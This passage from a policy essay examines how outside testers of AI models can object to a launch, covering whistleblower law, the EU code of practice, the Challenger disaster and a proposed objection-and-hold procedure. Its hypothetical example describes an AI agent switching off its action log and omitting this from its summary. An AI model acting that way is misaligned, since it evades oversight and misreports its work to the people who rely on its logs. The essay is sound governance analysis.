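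This immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of contract. A court may refuse to enforce an NDA that would conceal a crime, but a tester can't be certain of this in advance. The Act also doesn't stop the developer from ending the tester's access. And because it refers to federal, state and local officials, it may not cover an American tester's report to the EU's AI Office.

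The second rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct a person who reports a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and it also protects people who aren't employees. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over its agreements with departing staff. In 2024 a J.P. Morgan company paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

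Suppose a developer tells investors that all outside testers have approved its new model, and a tester knows this is false. The tester could report the statement to the SEC as possible fraud. But any investigation would focus on what the company told investors, and the SEC has no general power to decide whether an AI model is safe.

A dangerous but lawful release falls outside both rules. A developer might follow its published framework, describe its tests accurately and tell its investors the truth about the risks, and a tester might still think the safeguards far too weak. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would give the tester no immunity in that case because there is no suspected violation to report, and the SEC rule wouldn't help because there is no possible breach of securities law.

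The EU directive gives broader protection because it covers contracts as well as trade secrets. A whistleblower who reasonably believes that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no contract can remove this right. If the whistleblower suffers a disadvantage afterwards, the company has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive forbids retaliation, including blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services early, which are more realistic threats to an outside tester than demotion. British law similarly makes an NDA void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected report.

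### The EU code on outside evaluation

A tester's objection can also reach the AI Office without whistleblowing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter calls for developers of the most powerful models to have independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

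Evaluators should get suitable access, enough computing power and enough time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most evaluations, not a fixed minimum, so a developer could defend a shorter test by arguing that several evaluators together had enough time.

The developer has to send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release and include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If an evaluator's report advises against release, that advice might therefore reach the AI Office. However, it may arrive only as the model goes on sale, and the code doesn't require the developer to wait for a response.

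The code gives stronger publication rights to independent evaluators who study models after release. Developers promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators have to meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data and following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. This limit doesn't apply to testing before release.

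### One biologist in California and in Germany

Suppose an American developer pays a self-employed biologist to test a model for two weeks. She finds that the model can correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, and that the filters miss one such answer in ten. The developer's experts accept her figures but consider the remaining risk tolerable under the company's framework, and the launch is six days away.

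If the tester works in California, SB 53 doesn't protect her because she is a contractor. The state's general whistleblower law doesn't protect her either, and she would have a weak claim to being an employee after a two-week job. She also has no violation to report, since the developer has followed its framework and published nothing false. She can repeat her objection to the company, use its compliance line if the company's policy covers her, and consult a lawyer. If she sends her results to the Attorney General, she risks being sued and losing her next contract, and the Attorney General may have no power to act.

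She has more legal protection if she learns that the framework required a second test of the filters and that staff skipped it. She can then report a suspected breach of SB 53 in confidence, with immunity from trade-secret claims. The developer could still refuse to hire her again.

Suppose the tester lives in Berlin. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act (2023) covers people who learn of a breach through their professional activity, including the self-employed. She could argue that releasing the model with weak filters would break the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. She could report this to the AI Office or to the external reporting office at Germany's Federal Office of Justice, without going to the developer first. If her belief was reasonable, the NDA wouldn't make her liable for information she needed to disclose. The developer also couldn't lawfully cancel her contract in retaliation.

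Her German case has two weak points. The German Act lists the areas of law it covers, so unless the list includes the AI Act, the developer could argue that the German Act doesn't cover her report. She would then have to rely on the AI Act itself, which applies the directive to reports of AI Act breaches. Her contract may also specify Californian law and courts, and a judge in San Francisco might not apply the German protection.

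The tester is still clearly better off in Berlin, where she has a legal argument that fits her concern and a regulator that can act on it. But neither California nor Germany gives her a right to an answer within six days, and her report doesn't automatically delay the launch.

### Would a safe harbour help?

Researchers who test a public model without an invitation risk losing their accounts, and the developer might also threaten them with legal action under anti-hacking laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Developers could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies.

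Criminals might pose as researchers to get the protection. Independent vetting would make this harder, and researchers who harmed users or published dangerous details would lose the protection. A more basic weakness is that the promise is voluntary, so a developer could refuse to make it or limit it with narrow terms.

Governments could make safe harbours for outside evaluators compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended both these safe harbours and whistleblower protections. It named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments of transparency. SB 53 repeats that sentence almost word for word in its opening findings but omits third-party evaluations, and it contains no safe harbour for evaluators.

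The 2024 proposal would do little for testers contracted to examine a model before release. They already have permission to attack the model, so they gain almost nothing from a promise not to sue them for it. Their legal risk begins when they tell somebody about the results, and a safe harbour for research wouldn't cancel an NDA they had signed.

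## What would a formal route of objection contain?

An outside tester who advises against a launch has no general right to an answer, either in law or under developers' published policies. Engineers, nuclear workers and company auditors have faced similar problems for much longer. When they object to a client's or employer's actions, someone has to decide who must answer, how soon, and whether work stops in the meantime.

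### The engineers who advised against launching Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, told NASA by telephone that Challenger should not launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

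NASA's managers disputed the evidence. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. About half an hour later, they recommended the launch, although their engineers still objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded in its 1986 report that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

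Thiokol had something close to a veto that night, because the NASA managers on the call wouldn't go ahead without its agreement, so they had a strong reason to press it to change its answer. An evaluation firm that hopes for more work from a developer would face the same pressure if a model's release depended on its consent. Thiokol's engineers had no procedure for taking their objection past the managers at Thiokol and NASA. Two of them, Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, later testified to the commission. Thiokol then reduced their roles and restored McDonald's position only after protests in Congress.

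### Procedures for nuclear sites and company audits

Contractors run most of the nuclear weapons plants and laboratories that the US Department of Energy owns. The department's Order 442.2 sets out a process for "differing professional opinions", which are technical concerns about the environment, safety or health that people haven't been able to resolve through the usual channels. Employees of contractors and subcontractors can use the process, as can the department's own staff. A panel of experts reviews the concern, a senior official decides, and the objector can appeal.

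Submitting an opinion doesn't stop the work. A separate federal rule on worker safety, 10 CFR Part 851, lets contractors' workers stop work when they discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard. This division makes sense at a nuclear site, where a leaking valve can't wait for a panel but a dispute about a building's design usually can. An objection to an AI model is more like the design dispute, except that the release may be only a few days away.

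Company auditors have a much faster procedure. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act at a listed company must inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it properly, and this failure would justify a changed audit report or the auditor's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

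| Case or procedure | Who has to answer? | By when? | Does work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Nobody owed the engineers a written answer | Thiokol's managers decided within about half an hour | NASA's managers would not launch without Thiokol's agreement |
| Department of Energy | A senior official | After an expert panel's review | Not because of the opinion; a separate rule covers serious hazards |
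| Section 10A | Management and the board, then the company notifies the SEC | One business day for the notice | No |

Section 10A has two features that would help an outside tester. It protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports, and it makes reporting a legal duty, so a client can't easily ask an auditor to keep quiet as a favour. But the duty arises only from an illegal act, and releasing a dangerous model is often legal. A route for AI would need a different trigger, such as a tester's signed statement that the release would create a serious risk.

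### What the proposals for AI would give an objector

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, comes closest to proposing a formal route of objection. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published it in September 2026. The paper compares four arrangements for an embedded evaluator who has a serious concern. In the first, there is no formal procedure. In the other three, the evaluator can go to a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body.

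METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, seems to have had no formal procedure, but when METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. However, fixing a bug is cheap and makes the company safer immediately, while postponing a launch can be very expensive. The quick repair is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would respond as readily to advice against a release.

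Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating concerns in stages. A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be accountable for reviewing the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As embedded assessments mature, the evaluator could also send a largely unredacted report to a government body if the company's procedures had failed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this last step could make developers less willing to give evaluators access while the arrangement remains voluntary.

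The developer would also have to publish its response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. That is close to the reasoned answer a tester would want, but the paper sets no deadline for the response and doesn't require the developer to delay a launch until it responds. Evaluators would publish at least every three months, so a model could easily be released between two reports. Charnock and colleagues wrote mainly about AI that developers use internally. They excluded pre-release tests, because those usually need less access, and did not examine which concerns should trigger escalation.

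Other proposals would help an objector less directly. Brundage and colleagues want boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, to receive full, unredacted audit reports. If a report advised against a release, the board would read that advice in the auditor's own words. Brundage and colleagues also want a structured process that lets the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In a dispute over a launch, this would help separate a tester's factual mistakes from opinions the developer dislikes.

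Apollo Research argues for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine how a model developed during training and how the developer responded to warning signs. An evaluator who finds a fault could learn from these records that the developer saw it months earlier and did nothing. Apollo's principles for embedded work also include the right to describe the conditions and limits of that work. These proposals concern access and publication, but they could give an objector much better evidence.

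The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter in September 2026 with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. NPR identifies the forum's chair as Conrad Stosz of Transluce, so evaluators are proposing terms for their own work. According to Charnock and colleagues, the conditions include full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and no significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations generally.

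| Proposal | Main subject | Use to a tester who objects to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Embedded evaluators | A senior recipient, escalation to the board and a public response, but no deadline or pause |
| Brundage and colleagues | Audits of whole companies | The board sees the unredacted report |
| Apollo Research | Access to training records; freedom to describe limits | Stronger evidence about a fault's origin |
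| Evaluators' open letter | Independence of embedded evaluators | Control over what the evaluator publishes |
| AEF-1 | Conditions for outside evaluations | A better basis for reaching a conclusion |

Editorial control would let a tester say that a launch was a mistake, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to consider that opinion before the launch. Tom's Guide goes a little further, arguing that researchers need the freedom to publish what they find "even if it delays a launch", but it doesn't propose a procedure for the delay.

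### An objection on day 8

Suppose a small firm has ten working days to test an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The developer plans to launch it on day 13. On day 8, the firm asks the agent to tidy a company's files. In 9 of 60 runs, the agent switches off the log of its actions and doesn't mention this in its final summary. The firm thinks the launch should wait.

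Today the firm would probably tell its contact and put the problem in its report. A formal route might work like this instead:

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 | The firm sends a one-page objection to the developer's head of safety |
| 9 | The firm and the developer's engineers try to reproduce the fault together |
| 10 | The head of safety replies in writing |
| 11 | The firm finds the reply inadequate and takes the matter to the board's safety committee |
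| 13 | The planned launch date arrives, and a hold of up to five working days begins |
| 16 | The firm finishes testing a repaired version and withdraws its objection |

The objection should name the version the firm tested, describe the fault and its frequency, and explain why the fault is a reason to delay. It should also say what would change the firm's mind. Here the firm might write that it will withdraw the objection if the developer shows that another safeguard catches the agent every time. Apollo's original advice on Claude Opus 4 did not include such a condition.

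A named recipient makes it harder for a warning to get lost before it reaches senior decision-makers, as the Thiokol engineers' warning did. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a single employee may want to play down a difficult finding, or may lack the authority to act on it. The testing firm should therefore get a dated receipt and be able to go to the board without the recipient's permission.

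### The written reply

The head of safety has two working days to answer. That is very little time for a hard technical question, and a hurried reply may be worse than none. The developer could be allowed to take longer, as long as it doesn't launch the model before answering.

In this case the developer replies that its monitoring system would stop any agent that switched off a log. The firm had tested the agent without that system, so the reply might answer the objection. The firm asks the developer to run the monitor on the nine runs in which the agent did this, and it catches six. The agent would have gone undetected in 3 of the 60 runs, or 5 per cent, and the firm maintains its objection.

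A developer's lawyers may dislike this exchange because, if the agent later hides a costly mistake from a customer, the customer could use the objection in court to show that the developer knew about the fault. Charnock and colleagues note that documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them with an evaluator. A developer worried about this might send a vague reply that admits nothing, or ask testers to report everything by telephone.

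A law could prevent courts from treating a developer's reply to an objection as an admission of fault. But a law that kept the objection out of court entirely would remove one of the developer's best reasons to take it seriously. A written reply could also help the developer. If it investigated the objection and gave good reasons for going ahead, the reply would be evidence that it had acted responsibly.

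The tester needs protection too, because the developer might sue over an objection that turned out to be wrong and cost it weeks of sales. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract include a safe harbour for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, and they want victims of careless work to still have a remedy. A contract between the tester and the developer couldn't stop somebody else, such as an investor, from suing.

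### The board and the hold

On day 11 the firm sends its objection and the developer's reply to the board's safety committee. Both should be unedited, so that nobody can soften them in a summary. Board members may not be able to judge the technical dispute themselves. The Department of Energy's panel is a good model for helping them, but the process would need to be much quicker. The firm and the developer could agree on a few independent experts before testing starts, and one of these experts could advise the committee within two or three days.

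The hold begins only if the objection is still unresolved on the planned launch date, so an objection raised early in the testing window might not delay the launch. It ends after five working days unless the committee extends it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on a release, and five working days would allow one more round.

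In the example, the developer changes the agent's permissions so that it can no longer switch off the log. The developer gives the new version to the firm, which repeats the task automatically 600 times without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate for this task is 0.5 per cent. The firm accepts this and withdraws its objection on day 16. The launch goes ahead three working days late.

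The committee might instead have decided on day 16 that a 5 per cent rate was acceptable because the agent could reach only unimportant files. The developer would then have launched the original version against the firm's advice. The route would still have worked as intended, since people with authority over the launch would have considered the objection and given their reasons.

Testers might use holds strategically. A firm that has fallen behind might want another week, and a tester who opposes AI development in general might object to every model. Requiring specific evidence and a condition for withdrawal would filter out some of these objections, and each testing organisation could be limited to one hold per launch. But lack of time can be an honest reason to object, and a firm that received the model three days before launch should be able to say that it couldn't finish an essential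 test.

It would be better to penalise testers for fabricated evidence and other bad faith than to fine them for mistaken objections. Honest testers would often be wrong, and fines would soon discourage them from objecting. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also keep a record of each firm's objections and what later investigation found.

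### Publication, regulators and retaliation

If the developer launches the model despite an unresolved objection, the system card should include both the objection and the reply. For the withdrawn objection in the example, a shorter note on the fault and the repair would be enough. In either case, the developer could remove details that would help an attacker, but the card should still say that the tester objected.

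Someone could leak the objection before the launch, and the hold makes this more likely because it gives more people more time to talk. A leak could damage the developer's business, and details of a security flaw could help hackers. The developer can reduce the risk by limiting how many people see the documents, but it can't eliminate it.

Testers without a good way to object also have reasons to leak. In 2024 more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for direct ways to report problems, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that only "gotcha" moments, which catch a company unprepared, had any effect. Testers have much less reason to go to a journalist before launch if they know their objection will be published on launch day.

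A regulator could receive notice only when a developer launches a model despite an unresolved objection about severe danger. As under Section 10A, the developer could have one business day to send both documents, and the tester could send them if the developer did not. In the United States, the regulator might have no power to stop the launch, but it would have the objection on file if something went wrong and could compare it with objections to other developers' models.

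Protection from retaliation is the hardest part to write into a contract, because a developer can choose not to invite the testing firm again. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, an experienced AI auditor, named the lack of such protection as one of the barriers auditors face. The contract could guarantee the firm access until the dispute ends, and promise it either a test of the next comparable model or a written explanation of why it wasn't invited. The developer could invent an explanation, but a pattern would emerge if it dropped every firm that objected.

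Retaliation can also come from the tester's own employer. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators protected from their evaluation organisation as well as from the developer. If researchers at an evaluation firm wanted to object but its director feared losing the contract, they would be in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. The route could let them attach a signed dissent to the firm's report, and the firm could respond to the dissent but not remove it.

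### Should an objection stop the launch automatically?

A reply, a review and a short hold leave the final decision with the developer. Some people will think this is too weak a check on a company with a financial interest in launching. The obvious alternative is a veto, which would block the release for as long as the tester objected.

Suppose 5 per cent of planned launches have a serious defect. Testers object to 60 per cent of the defective ones and mistakenly object to 10 per cent of the sound ones. These rates are invented, but they describe fairly good testers. Out of 1,000 launches, the result would be:

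| | Serious defect | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester objects | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Tester does not object | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 objections, or 24 per cent, are correct. Most are false alarms because sound launches outnumber defective ones 19 to 1, and even a low error rate across that many sound launches produces many mistakes. A developer that knew these figures could truthfully say that its testers were usually wrong when they objected.

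Ignoring objections would still be foolish, because a launch that draws one has a 24 per cent chance of a serious defect, compared with 5 per cent for launches overall. The testers also miss 20 defective launches, so a launch without an objection still has a 2.3 per cent chance of a serious defect.

Of the 125 objections, 30 are correct, but nobody yet knows which. One policy would stop every launch for 30 days, which we assume is long enough to find and repair any real defect. Another would hold each launch for three days while independent experts review the objection, and stop it for 30 more days only if they agree with the tester. Suppose the experts uphold 80 per cent of the correct objections and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones.

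| | Automatic 30-day stop | Three-day review first |
|---|---|---|
| Launches held for review | 0 | 125 |
| Launches stopped for 30 days | 125 | 43 |
| Total delay | 3,750 days | 1,665 days |
| Defective launches caught | 30 | 24 |

The review more than halves the total delay and still catches most of the defects that the testers found. It lets six more defective models through than the automatic stop does. Catching those six would take another 2,085 days of delay, or about 350 days per model. That much delay isn't justified if the defect makes an agent occasionally delete the wrong files, especially since the developer can fix it after launch.

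An automatic stop could be better than a review if the possible harm is very severe. Suppose each day of delay costs $10 million, including the developer's losses and the benefits that users miss. The automatic stop then costs about $3.5 billion for each additional defect it catches. Under OpenAI's framework, severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a defect had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected damage would be $5 billion, and the automatic stop would be worth its cost. At a 0.1 per cent chance, the expected damage would be $500 million, and the review would be better.

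Money is a crude measure of a disaster that could also kill thousands of people, and nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. But the calculation is still a reason to treat objections differently according to the possible harm. For most faults, the launch could go ahead when the hold expires. For a credible objection about a biological weapon, or about a model released for anyone to download, which can't be recalled, the launch could wait until the reviewers were satisfied that the danger was acceptable, so an inconclusive review would hold up the developer.

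The results also depend heavily on the invented rates. If testers objected to only 2 per cent of sound launches, 61 per cent of their objections would be correct. If they objected to 20 per cent, the figure would fall to 14 per cent. Nobody has measured the real rates, and they may be getting worse. Anka Reuel, a co-author of Charnock's who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testers' results vary more as they move from single models to systems of several agents.

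Giving each tester a veto would produce many more false alarms. If five testers examined every model and made mistakes independently, at least one would object to 41 per cent of sound launches. Only about 11 per cent of the launches that drew an objection would be defective. Requiring two objections would raise that figure to 37 per cent while still catching 91 per cent of defective launches. But requiring two objections works only if the testers look for the same things. If one organisation tests for biological dangers and the others test for hacking or deception, the others may be unable to confirm its objection.

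A veto would also change how testers behaved. Some would become more careful, while others would hesitate to object because the consequences were so great. Developers would press testers to change their minds, as NASA's managers pressed Thiokol, and would have a stronger reason to choose agreeable testers. They would have less reason to pressure a tester who could trigger only a short review.

Some outsiders can stop work. Charnock and colleagues mention that American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. But the inspector works for the government, and the slaughterhouse can't replace an inspector it dislikes. Inspectors also apply public standards to a product they have seen thousands of times. Testers of a new AI model have neither the inspector's independence nor agreed standards for deciding what is safe enough. If a government wanted someone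 to have the power to stop launches, it would do better to give that power to a regulator, which could use testers' objections as evidence.

### Can a developer avoid objections by choosing its testers?

Even a route of objection without a veto gives developers a reason to prefer testers who rarely object. Suppose a developer can choose between a firm that has objected to three of the last ten models it tested and one that has never objected. The second firm may be less careful or may have tested better models, but either way it is less likely to delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in one-off assessments, because developers may be more willing to commission them when they expect a favourable result.

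Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Having an independent body assign testers from a list of qualified organisations would be a stronger measure. The developer could reject a tester for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but couldn't choose the replacement. Assigned testers might sometimes be a worse match, since the developer often knows best which specialists its model requires. To address this, the body could let the developer specify the expertise but not the organisation.

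A formal route of objection could also protect testers' funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. A testing firm that objected to one developer's release would then be less likely to lose its income. But the money would still come from developers, who might all dislike testers who delay launches. The fund would protect objectors better if its managers couldn't consider past objections when awarding grants.

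If a voluntary route is too demanding, a developer could also choose not to invite outside testers. This is the strongest argument against demanding too much, because a tester who can only advise is more useful than one who never sees the model. The argument is weaker where a law or code already calls for outside evaluation, as in the EU. It also applies much more to long holds on a release and reports to regulators than to a written reply, which might take a senior employee an afternoon.

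Developers could therefore start with the parts that leave them in control of the launch date. A company could name a recipient for objections, promise an answer before launch and publish any objection that remains unresolved. If its testers then objected to every model on flimsy grounds, the company would have evidence against adding a hold. But launching while an objection was still under review would be hard to justify if testers objected rarely and were often right.
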